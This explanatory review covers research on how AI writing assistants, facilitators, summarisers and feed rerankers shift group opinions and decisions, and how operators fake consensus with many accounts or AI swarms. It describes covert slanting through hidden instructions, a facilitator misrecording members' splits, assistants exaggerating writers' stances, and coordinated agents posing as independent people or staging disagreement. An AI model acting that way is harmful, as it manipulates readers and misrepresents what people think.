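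A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs and their authors without knowing that AI had written any of them. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more politically extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and made their text seem 23.4 points more informative. Writers also seemed friendlier and less angry, and the odds that readers placed them in a higher education bracket rose more than fivefold.

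The distortion was largest when the model had only a rating or bullet points to work from, and about half as large when it had the writer's whole paragraph to improve or rewrite. A forum member who asks an assistant to polish a finished comment therefore risks less distortion than one who asks it to write the comment from a line of notes.

A writing assistant could help people who struggle to write get a fair hearing, because it boosted how confident writers seemed far more when their own words sounded hesitant than when they already sounded sure. But readers also lose information. If every resident of a town sounds educated, calm and certain, others can no longer tell who is angry or has doubts. Most writers welcomed seeming clearer but did not want to seem more extreme.

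Röttger and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, they showed a new group of 669 writers a pop-up describing the distortions, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. The pop-up had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. Warnings also failed in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which measured attitude shift instead.

The second remedy was to instruct the model to preserve the writer's stance. With this instruction, the gap in perceived extremity was 6.2 points instead of 7.4, a difference that could be due to chance. For the third remedy, Röttger and colleagues trained software on the readers' ratings to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem. The assistant drafted several versions, and the software chose the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the gap to 3.4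 points, but writers preferred the AI text in only 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9. The selected versions were also somewhat less clear and confident, qualities that people liked. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has little commercial reason to adopt this remedy.

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether the distortions affect readers. When readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, they gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. This advantage reached 2.87 points where the AI had distorted the writer most and was absent where it had distorted little. They conclude that the distortion itself drives these effects. That is less certain than they suggest, because distortion was strongest where the human paragraph was weakest, and readers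 may simply have found a competent paragraph more convincing than a poor one.

### Rehearsing with a chatbot

AI can also influence a discussion before anyone writes a comment, if people first talk the subject through with a chatbot. Song, Yang and colleagues studied this in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), using 83 students and a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The topic was whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot always opposed the student, always agreed, or gave one argument for each side. The student then discussed the same topic with a person, who was in fact a research assistant following a script that began with disagreement and moved towards consensus.

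After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59 per cent of students changed their stated position, compared with 33 per cent after the agreeing chatbot and 31 per cent after the balanced one. A move to "not sure" counted as a change. These changes happened before the students met their human partner, although parts of the paper present them as changes during the later discussion. The paper's summary table also lists the opposing chatbot's effect as significantly larger than both others, but the detailed results show a significant difference only from the balanced one. Even that difference would not be significant under the stricter threshold for multiple comparisons that Song and colleagues apply elsewhere.

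The effect on the human conversation is more relevant to a forum. Students who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with their partner in 49 per cent of exchanges, compared with 31 per cent after the opposing chatbot. Open disagreement was rare in every group. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this difference because it treats the 502 exchanges as independent, though each student contributed about six of them. The result is best taken as an early sign that a private conversation with a chatbot can change how someone treats the next person they talk to. Other forum members would have no way of knowing that the conversation had taken place.

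### From the laboratory to a forum

The largest attitude shifts came from assistants that researchers had deliberately made one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to learn what such a tool could do, and Bhat and colleagues caution that the persuasive effects may depend on a strong bias. An assistant that leans slightly, or only on some topics, would presumably have a smaller effect, but these experiments did not vary the strength of the bias.

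Participants were also paid to write on a topic someone else had chosen. People who join a thread about closing their own street know more and care more, so they may edit more carefully. But Röttger and colleagues found much the same distortions when they excluded writers who reported little knowledge of or interest in the issue. The shift also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, which suggests that it wasn't limited to careless participants.

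Attitudes were measured soon after the writing, and Dolan reports that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use. In the conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the opinion change had disappeared within five to ten months. A writer's shift may fade too, but the comment stays in the thread, where other members can read it and count its writer as one more genuine supporter.

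If half of the twenty people in the Mill Lane thread used an assistant as biased as the one in the 2023 experiment, and it raised their support by the same ten percentage points, support in the whole thread would rise by five points, or one person in twenty. This estimate leaves out any effect of the altered comments on other readers, which could make the total larger. None of these experiments measured the total effect in real threads with a comparison group.

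### Which way do today's assistants lean?

The best evidence on commercial models is about how they present a writer's opinion. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, three models nearly always made opinions seem more confident, more extreme and more cheerful to readers. Making opinions seem more extreme favours neither left nor right. In a thread with equal numbers on each side, it could make the two camps seem further apart without changing the average opinion. The models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

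Much less is settled about whether assistants favour particular positions. *IssueBench* (2025) defines an issue bias as a consistent tendency to express one stance on an issue, and tests eight models for it. Its almost 2.5 million prompts combine 212 political issues from real conversations with AI systems, each phrased in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests. The paper also notes that people would sometimes want a consistent stance, so a bias is not necessarily a fault.

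Other researchers have measured political leaning with questionnaires. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), for example, reported that ChatGPT had a pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation. But *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that such audits pick up a model's tendency to give answers that would please whoever seems to be testing it. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that the way researchers construct their prompts can also distort the stance they measure.

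These problems matter for writing assistance because the user normally supplies a position, so a model that leans left on a questionnaire may still write a good conservative comment for a conservative user. The lean could affect the text more when the writer is undecided or gives the assistant only a topic. Bhat and colleagues note that most autocomplete systems in use claim to avoid overt political content, which would limit the effect on national politics. That policy would be less likely to cover a dispute over a school street, where the assistant could still suggest points about safety more often than points about deliveries.

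It is therefore uncertain how much, if at all, the suggestions from assistants built into email programs, browsers and forums are slanted, and the slant can change without notice. A company could add a hidden instruction overnight, like the one in the 2023 experiment, and writers would see only slightly different suggestions in grey text.

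## Do AI facilitators and summaries change what a group decides?

An AI facilitator's choices in guiding a conversation can affect all of it, whereas a writing assistant affects one person's text at a time.

Suppose the Mill Lane forum installs a facilitator and tells it to be neutral. The facilitator can still ask the baker by name what she thinks, which puts deliveries on the agenda. It can repeat one resident's remark about closing the lane only three days a week, which turns it into a proposal that everyone has to answer. It can announce after forty comments that the group seems to agree, which makes anyone who still objects seem to be holding things up. It also has to leave most of the thread out of its summary.

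The more often a facilitator speaks, the more of these choices it makes, and language models tend to step in more often than human experts would. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, asked ten experts in computational social science to read six-comment excerpts from real discussions and judge whether a facilitator should step in. Most of the experts left most excerpts alone. Six open-source language models given the same guidelines recommended stepping in much more often, and with more confidence. The experts disagreed with each other, so there is no correct rate to compare the models with.

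### Dividing money between charities

Parisi and colleagues ran their charity experiments in November 2025 to test whether facilitators of this kind change decisions. Participants chatted by text in groups of three, using animal names. In each of three rounds, they saw three charities from a pool of nine, and each person privately divided a budget among the three. The group then talked for up to five minutes, and each person divided the budget again. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

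Study 1 had 204 participants in 68 groups. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, each with a short prompt to help the group settle on an exact split. Study 2 had 675 participants in 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had three rounds in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a "principles-based" facilitator that was meant to step in only when it detected one of six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons. Both facilitators in Study 2 had prompts to be neutral and not introduce ideas of their own.

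Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. The facilitators had little room to do better, since at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

The facilitators seemed to change where some of the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than in rounds without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An equal split would give each charity 33 per cent, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share.

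One of the published transcripts shows how the facilitators' tendency to restate unusual proposals could change how a group divides money. One participant had given 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to housing for orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50 per cent each and the orphans nothing, but was willing to change. The Gemini facilitator restated both splits, and the first participant then offered to go up to 50 as well. Although the facilitator had asked twice whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans, it proposed 50/50/0, the more extreme of the two splits. It asked the members to confirm and announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after the chat began. The members seemed pleased with the result.

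In another transcript, the facilitator, GPT-5 mini, changed the numbers by mistake. It opened with three ready-made splits and then kept averaging the members' answers. Near the end, one member asked for 40, 40 and 20, and said the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The facilitator recorded 40 for the rainforest and 20 for aid to Sudan, which moved about seven points of its proposed split from Sudan to the rainforest. The chat closed four seconds later, before anyone could object. The proposal didn't bind the members, who entered their final splits privately, but it was the last figure they saw.

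### How robust are the shifts?

The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so the number of comparisons matters. Study 2 had nine charities and two facilitators, which allows 18 comparisons with the rounds that had no facilitator. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one of these would look significant by chance alone. The paper reports no correction for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.003 (0.05/18). The result for the Global Fund for Women, reported as p < 0.001, would still be significant.

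A more serious problem is that three people who have just agreed on a split will give nearly the same answer, so their answers are not independent. The paper names its statistical test but does not state whether the test counted people or groups. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. If the test counted people, the true standard error could be up to √3 (about 1.7) times as large. The difference could then be as small as 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But the actual p-value may be well below 0.001, and the result would then remain significant after this correction too.

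The Global Fund for Women received a smaller share with each facilitator than without one. That is some evidence of a real effect, but both comparisons use the same rounds without a facilitator. If those rounds happened to include people who especially liked the charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. Measuring how much each person's allocation changed during the discussion would help rule this out, but the published comparison uses only the allocations afterwards.

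Two other findings are weaker. The paper reports that Gemini raised the share of an animal welfare charity in Study 1 compared with an "all-human baseline", but every round of Study 1 had a facilitator. The baseline must therefore come from other participants, so the comparison is not randomized. The paper also reports larger shifts for charities on which people's allocations varied more. It attributes this to the repetition of unusual proposals, but chance would produce the same pattern, because averages of more variable numbers vary more between samples.

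The shift against the Global Fund for Women is therefore plausible, but researchers need to test for it again, naming the charity in advance. They should also include human facilitators, which this study did not, because a person who restated proposals might have shifted the money just as much.

### Did people trust the process more?

According to the paper's abstract, participants reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where facilitators influenced the outcome. However, the questionnaire printed in the paper has no question about trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction in Study 2 was 4.5 with or without a facilitator. Average ratings for feeling heard and for how well the group worked together were 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator.

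When participants in the study chose between the rounds at the end, they favoured AI facilitation, and many of them explained that it had made sure everyone was heard. The transcripts don't support that explanation. Turns were about as unevenly distributed with a facilitator as without one, and the three members together wrote about 14 messages per discussion with a facilitator, compared with 15 without.

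In Study 1, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than four-fifths of all the words in their discussions. Participants preferred both to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less and whose groups wrote slightly more. A forum that only asked members whether they liked its facilitator could therefore choose the one that wrote the most, and would not learn whether it had influenced the outcome.

### More facts, but no better decision

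A facilitator can also affect which information a group hears, although this does not guarantee a different decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people a "hidden profile" task, in which the best option becomes clear only if members pool what they know. The groups had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With each favourable fact counted as +1, each neutral one as 0 and each unfavourable one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and Myloria scored highest on every member's list.

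Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions, to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons, and neither knew any of the facts.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues had specified this measure in advance. Human facilitators made no detectable difference. The AI probably did better because it called on people by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the humans. The table shows what happened to the extra information.

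| Condition | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One-time message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. Most groups with the AI facilitator mentioned enough facts to identify the best city, but fewer than a quarter chose it. Facts about Myloria, which everyone had initially favoured, were more closely associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that the facilitator made more information available but may not have changed how groups interpreted and weighed it.

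However, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on decisions. With about 70 groups in each condition, the results are compatible with the AI facilitator lowering a group's chance of choosing correctly by as much as 23 percentage points or raising it by as much as 6. The experiment could detect a change in the number of facts much more easily than a change in a yes-or-no outcome.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the charity study, where participation stayed uneven but some allocations changed, because the two studies used different measures and tasks. Alsobay and colleagues looked at whether the quietest member contributed a new fact, while Parisi and colleagues looked at how evenly members took turns. The charity groups needed to agree on a set of numbers and had a financial reason to do so quickly, so a facilitator that repeated one member's numbers gave them a convenient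 answer. In the city task, members already had a favourite, and the facilitator's list of pros and cons did not challenge it. Facilitators may therefore have more influence where people have weak preferences and need something to agree on, but neither experiment tested this directly.

### The Habermas Machine

Some AI systems write the group's position themselves. The best-known is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasised communication as a route to mutual understanding. Members of a small group answer a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the process has five steps:

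1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on that member's opinion. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for every member.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members see the leading candidates and rank them for real.
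5. The members write critiques of the winning statement. The machine uses them to draft and select revised statements, which the members also rank, before choosing between the first winner and the best revision.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule in step 4 affects whose views the statement reflects. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins, and the method has a further procedure for cases where no such candidate exists. Suppose three parents, the baker and her neighbour discuss Mill Lane, and the second model predicts the following ratings out of ten:

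| Candidate statement | Each of three parents | Baker and neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the lane to all cars | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Close it, but allow deliveries | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Leave it open | 1 | 8 | 3.8 |

Full closure wins under the Schulze method because three of the five people prefer it to each alternative. Allowing deliveries has the highest average rating, so it would win under a rule that compares averages. It would also win under a rule that protects whoever likes the result least, because nobody rates it below 6. Whoever chooses the rule can therefore change the result even when the opinions and candidates stay the same.

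An earlier version of the machine used ratings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains why rankings may be better. Ratings assume that one person's 9 means the same as another's, and members could gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But rankings lose information. In this example, they show that the baker puts full closure last, but not how much she dislikes it.

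Tessler and colleagues, several of whom helped build the machine, also summarise the results of the 2024 experiments. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the quality of the statements. The machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers before the critiques, but tended to give minorities more than their share afterwards.

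In a demographically representative British sample, groups shifted their views in the same direction on some topics. Researchers would need to compare them with similar groups that discussed the same questions without the AI to learn whether it caused the shifts.

### Does looking for agreement narrow the discussion?

Selecting statements by predicted agreement favors those that leave out whatever divides people. Everyone on Mill Lane could agree that children's safety and local businesses both matter, but that wouldn't settle whether the baker can receive flour at 8:15. A group may also need to know that its members disagree, and a well-worded compromise can hide the disagreement.

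The critique round partly answers the objection, because dissenters can complain about what the first statement left out, and their complaints influenced the revision more than their numbers alone would predict. Tessler and colleagues also point out that designers can change the voting rule to give minority views more weight. They say the machine is not meant to collect opinions or manage the live conversation, so a community could hold an open argument first and use the machine only to draft a statement.

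These answers work better for minority views that can fit into a compromise. If the baker opposes the closure outright, a statement that mentions her deliveries may give her concern due weight and still suggest more agreement than there is. Publishing the vote next to the statement would reduce this problem. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that language models are opaque and unpredictable, which can undermine the legitimacy of what the models produce. They argue that mediators should be designed to be fair and continuously monitored for fairness.

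### What summaries leave out

Most forums that use AI summaries ask an ordinary language model to write them, without an election or a critique round. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in this role. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugee policy. Another 4,500 people gave their own opinion and rated an AI summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers then trained a smaller model on these ratings to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary.

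The 18 models scored similarly overall, between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all of them represented minority opinions less well. Zhu and colleagues defined minority opinions in two ways. First, for each of two questions, they asked 1,000 new participants whether they thought they differed from most Americans. Opinions from people who answered yes scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed people's lives. Second, they used software to find opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen sets of the same size differed by only 0.001.

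The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Some who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary comments, often expressing doubt. Others had unusual ideas without realising it, such as one person who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

On the human raters' five-point scale, a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point, and 0.08 is about 0.6. The 0.036 gap is small for any one reader, but it appeared in all 18 models, so switching between them would not remove it. Some of the gap may come from the scoring model instead of the summaries. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, and it may be worse at recognising unusual opinions than common ones, even when a summary includes them.

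Zhu and colleagues tested two of the models with lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or the end. These detailed results don't support the paper's abstract, which also lists bias from comment order as a risk, or its introduction, which reports that summaries were sensitive to order. The test was narrow, but on this evidence a Mill Lane resident has more reason to worry about holding an uncommon view than about posting late.

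A summary could fairly give an uncommon view less space, since a point that one person in a hundred makes cannot take up a tenth of the text. But a single unusual comment may contain the fact that matters most, as in the city task, where some facts were known to only one member. A critique round like the Habermas Machine's would let people point out omissions before others relied on the summary. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, or whether weaker coverage of minority views changes what readers decide.

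### Changing the order of what people see

An AI system can also influence a discussion by changing which contributions people see first. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested this on the social network X in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, published in *Science*. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, they re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 consenting users without needing the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the software showed fewer of these posts to some participants and more to others.

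Seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The experiment measured feelings about a party, not a group's decision, so it doesn't show that re-ranking comments would change the vote on Mill Lane. But it took place in people's own feeds and had a randomly assigned comparison group, and the studies of writing assistants and facilitators didn't do both. The experiment also changed people's attitudes using only posts that other users had written, so forum members could check every comment for signs of AI authorship and still miss this kind of influence.

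## How can a few operators create the appearance of agreement?

An operator who controls several accounts can add opinions that nobody holds, whereas facilitators, summaries and ranked feeds work with opinions that real people have expressed. The resulting synthetic consensus can mislead even careful readers, because it is usually sensible to count how many people hold a view.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

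The classic argument is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013), it shows that a simple majority of independent, fallible lay people can be almost perfectly accurate if enough of them vote. Each person must be right more often than wrong. If everyone has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among five people is right 68 per cent of the time, rising to about 83 per cent with 21 people and about 98 per cent with 101. This happens because different people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

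Agreement stops being a reliable sign of accuracy if people copy each other's mistakes. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which group members who could see each other's predictions made more similar ones, which can make the group less accurate. Readers seem bad at allowing for this copying. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it came from independent primary sources or was a false consensus.

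Readers also use agreement to judge how many people want something, and for that purpose it matters much less whether those people formed their views independently. If fifteen parents all took their view of a road closure from the same leaflet, their agreement adds little to the leaflet's evidence about whether the closure would prevent accidents, but they are still fifteen residents with a stake in the decision. If one operator runs fifteen accounts, their agreement doesn't show that fifteen people judged the evidence or that fifteen residents hold that view.

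### Fifteen accounts and five residents

Suppose five residents of the town discuss moving the bus stop on Mill Lane, with two in favour and three against. An operator then posts support from fifteen accounts. The count is now 17 to 3, and apparent support has risen from 40 to 85 per cent, although no resident has changed their mind.

An undecided reader might take all twenty accounts for independent people, each with a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the move would be good for the town. Each person would then be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to support a good move as a bad one, so each supporter multiplies the odds that the move is good by 1.5 and each opponent divides them by the same amount. With 17 supporters and 3 opponents, the odds become 1.5¹⁴, or about 292 to 1 in favour. The five real opinions alone would give odds of 3 to 2 against.

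The fifteen accounts should count for nothing if the operator would have posted the same messages whether or not the move was a good idea. If the operator honestly supports the move and has judgment as good as a resident's, the fifteen accounts together count as one more opinion, which makes the count three against three.

### Counting independent opinions

Most discussions fall somewhere between full independence and full control. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group contains:

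n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people or accounts, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between pairs of their opinions. This correlation is 0 if knowing one opinion doesn't help you predict another, and 1 if the opinions always match.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from how much an average varies by chance. If each opinion has variance v, the average of n independent opinions has variance v/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair of opinions raises this to v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The effective number, n_eff, is the number of independent opinions whose average would vary just as much, so setting v/n_eff equal to the larger variance gives the formula.

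For twenty accounts with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more accounts barely raises this number, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Accounts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

In the bus-stop thread, 105 of the 190 possible pairs of accounts belong to the same operator. If the residents are independent, the average correlation is 105/190, or 0.55, and the effective number is 1.7, compared with 5 for the residents alone. The extra accounts make a simple head count much less informative because they give one person's view three-quarters of the weight.

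Votes can be correlated even when no operator controls them. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models voters who are influenced by an opinion leader, and the covariance between two votes grows with the square of that influence. If every voter copies the leader 70 per cent of the time, and the leader is no more accurate than they are, the correlation between two votes (ρ) is 0.7², or 0.49. Twenty real residents who copy one popular neighbour at that rate provide about as much evidence as two independent judgements of the facts.

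*The Phases of Hierarchy* cautions that the effective number does not show how often the majority will be right. Suppose the members of a very large group all copy the same member half the time and judge independently the other half. The effective number stays below two. But if each person is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time when members copy and almost always when they don't, or about 80 per cent overall. The formula also does not account for bias. An operator who has decided in advance to support the bus-stop move will always push the count the same way, and averaging cannot correct that.

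### Does the number of AI voices matter?

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several AI agents influence people more than one agent presenting the same arguments. Their 94 participants discussed two social issues with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one issue and opposed it on the other. Only the number of agents presenting the content differed between conditions.

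Participants' opinions moved further towards the agents' position when several agents argued against them, and became more extreme when several agreed with them. Participants also felt more social pressure. Five agents had no more influence than three, and more people in the five-agent condition rejected the arguments and moved the other way. Each condition had only about 31 people, so the difference between three and five agents is uncertain. The results suggest that repetition by different speakers can persuade people even when it adds no information. Song and colleagues point out that anyone can easily set up several agents on the same data, so the number of agents is not evidence of their accuracy.

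Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how the agents agreed and disagreed. Each of 127 people in Britain and the United States joined two group chats with three agents running on GPT-4o. One chat was about values or preferences, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. The other was about a fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Participants marked their opinion from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

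- In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed.
- In the shifting-majority condition, the chat began with one opposing agent, but a second switched sides in round three and the last in round four.

The table shows the average results across the four rounds, calculated from the published regression coefficients, and the share of participants who switched sides at least once. "Size" is the distance from a participant's first opinion in either direction. "Net" is movement towards the opposite side, so a negative number means participants became firmer in their first opinion.

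| Condition | Facts: size | Facts: net | Facts: switched | Values: size | Values: net | Values: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 31 | 12 | 46% | 11 | 4 | 12% |
| Minority | 24 | 13 | 26% | 11 | −2 | 9% |
| Shifting majority | 18 | 3 | 37% | 11 | −5 | 9% |

On factual questions, opinions moved furthest when all three agents disagreed with the participant, but much of this movement was back and forth. The net shift was about the same with one opposing agent as with three. The differences between conditions in net shift and in switching could be due to chance. In the majority condition, 10 of the 41 people stayed on the agents' side of their starting point in every round, compared with 14 of 43 in the minority condition. On questions of value, the arrangement of the agents made no reliable difference.

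The abstract of *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, presents stronger support for the power of a false majority than these findings do. It describes majority consensus as speeding up opinion change and inflating confidence. In the full results, confidence changed more in the majority condition in the middle rounds, but those changes included falls as well as rises, and the average rise was not reliably larger than in the other conditions. By the last round, confidence on factual questions had risen more in the shifting-majority condition than in the minority condition. Some participants seem to have treated the growing agreement as additional evidence.

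Unanimity also made some people suspicious. One participant wrote that "it looked coordinated or scripted" and asked why nobody had raised a counterpoint. Participants rated the agents in the minority condition as more trustworthy than those in the majority condition. An operator might therefore do better by having a few of its accounts pretend to disagree, although the experiment did not test this.

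Lee and Lee suggest that interfaces should show whether agents share a memory, tools or sources, and should highlight when they repeat the same evidence. A company that builds a group chat could do this because it runs the agents, but a covert operator on a forum has reason to hide that its agents are connected. Participants in both experiments knew that they were talking to AI agents, so the results don't show how they would have responded to accounts they believed were human.

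### Forty rounds in a mixed group

In ordinary threads, people and AI agents may also influence each other over many exchanges. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using groups of 24 with different proportions of agents. Each group played 40 rounds of a description game. In every round, software paired the members at random and showed both partners the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric shapes. Each partner wrote one sentence describing it, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. There was no correct answer, so any description could become the group's convention.

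The human players came from Chinese universities. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. All the agents in the main experiment used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and were told to maximise their own score. Nobody told the agents to promote a particular description. The table shows how similar the sentences in each group were by the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

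| Share of agents | Humans | Agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the humans agree, while a larger share hindered agreement. When agents made up 75 per cent of the group, agreement was strong again, but all the ideas that lasted to the end had first spread among the agents, and humans had not used them early on. The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen listed triangles and squares.

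The agents' influence began to grow at a lower share. From 33.3 per cent upwards, humans moved towards the agents' original way of describing the figure more than agents moved towards theirs. Chen and colleagues also report that agents at this share contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words. This figure is already adjusted for group size, so 50 per cent would mean influence in proportion to numbers. If every word had the same score, 60.7 per cent would correspond to agents making about 44 per cent of the early uses, which is more than their third of the group but not almost twice it.

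After the game, each person reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether the partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. When AI agents were 50 per cent of the group or less, people were less willing to adopt a sentence they thought an agent had written. When agents were 75 per cent, people were more willing to adopt such a sentence, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to pressure to conform. People were generally more willing to adopt sentences close to the group's typical description, and agents increasingly wrote such sentences as their numbers grew.

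That explanation is plausible, but the reversal rests on at most 54 ratings from six people. The suspected AI sentences showed no statistically significant change in how typical they were. People in the 75 per cent group also agreed less with the final description than those in the low-agent group, so they were going along with a convention they didn't especially like.

The study's 127 human participants were just enough for one group in each of its eight conditions, so chance events in a single group could explain part of the pattern. Statistical tests that compare individuals within a group cannot rule this out. No group had between 50 and 75 per cent agents, so the share at which agents take over is unknown. The game also paid people to match each other, whereas a forum member loses no money by disagreeing.

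The agents influenced the group because they described the figure in similar ways before the first exchange, since they ran on the same model, and changed their descriptions less than humans did. When agents running on a smaller model made up 33.3 per cent of a group, they could not keep their descriptions consistent, and the group reached a similarity of 0.73 instead of 0.53. Accounts that use the same model may therefore have correlated opinions even if different people operate them. Even if a moderator correctly concludes that ten AI accounts have ten separate operators, those accounts could express far fewer than ten independent views.

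### From many accounts to a swarm

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) argues that AI will let one operator create synthetic consensus across whole societies. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

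Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same message on a fixed schedule, which made them easier to catch. A swarm could make the same claim while posing as a worried parent in one community and a sceptical engineer in another. Readers who saw it in both places might think that two unrelated groups had reached the same conclusion. The accounts could also like each other's posts, which would make the view appear popular and might lead a platform to show it to more people.

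Direct evidence supports some parts of this argument and shows that most of the components exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans, and laboratory work in which language models shifted people's deeply held beliefs. Researchers have also combined language models with memory, planning and communication between agents.

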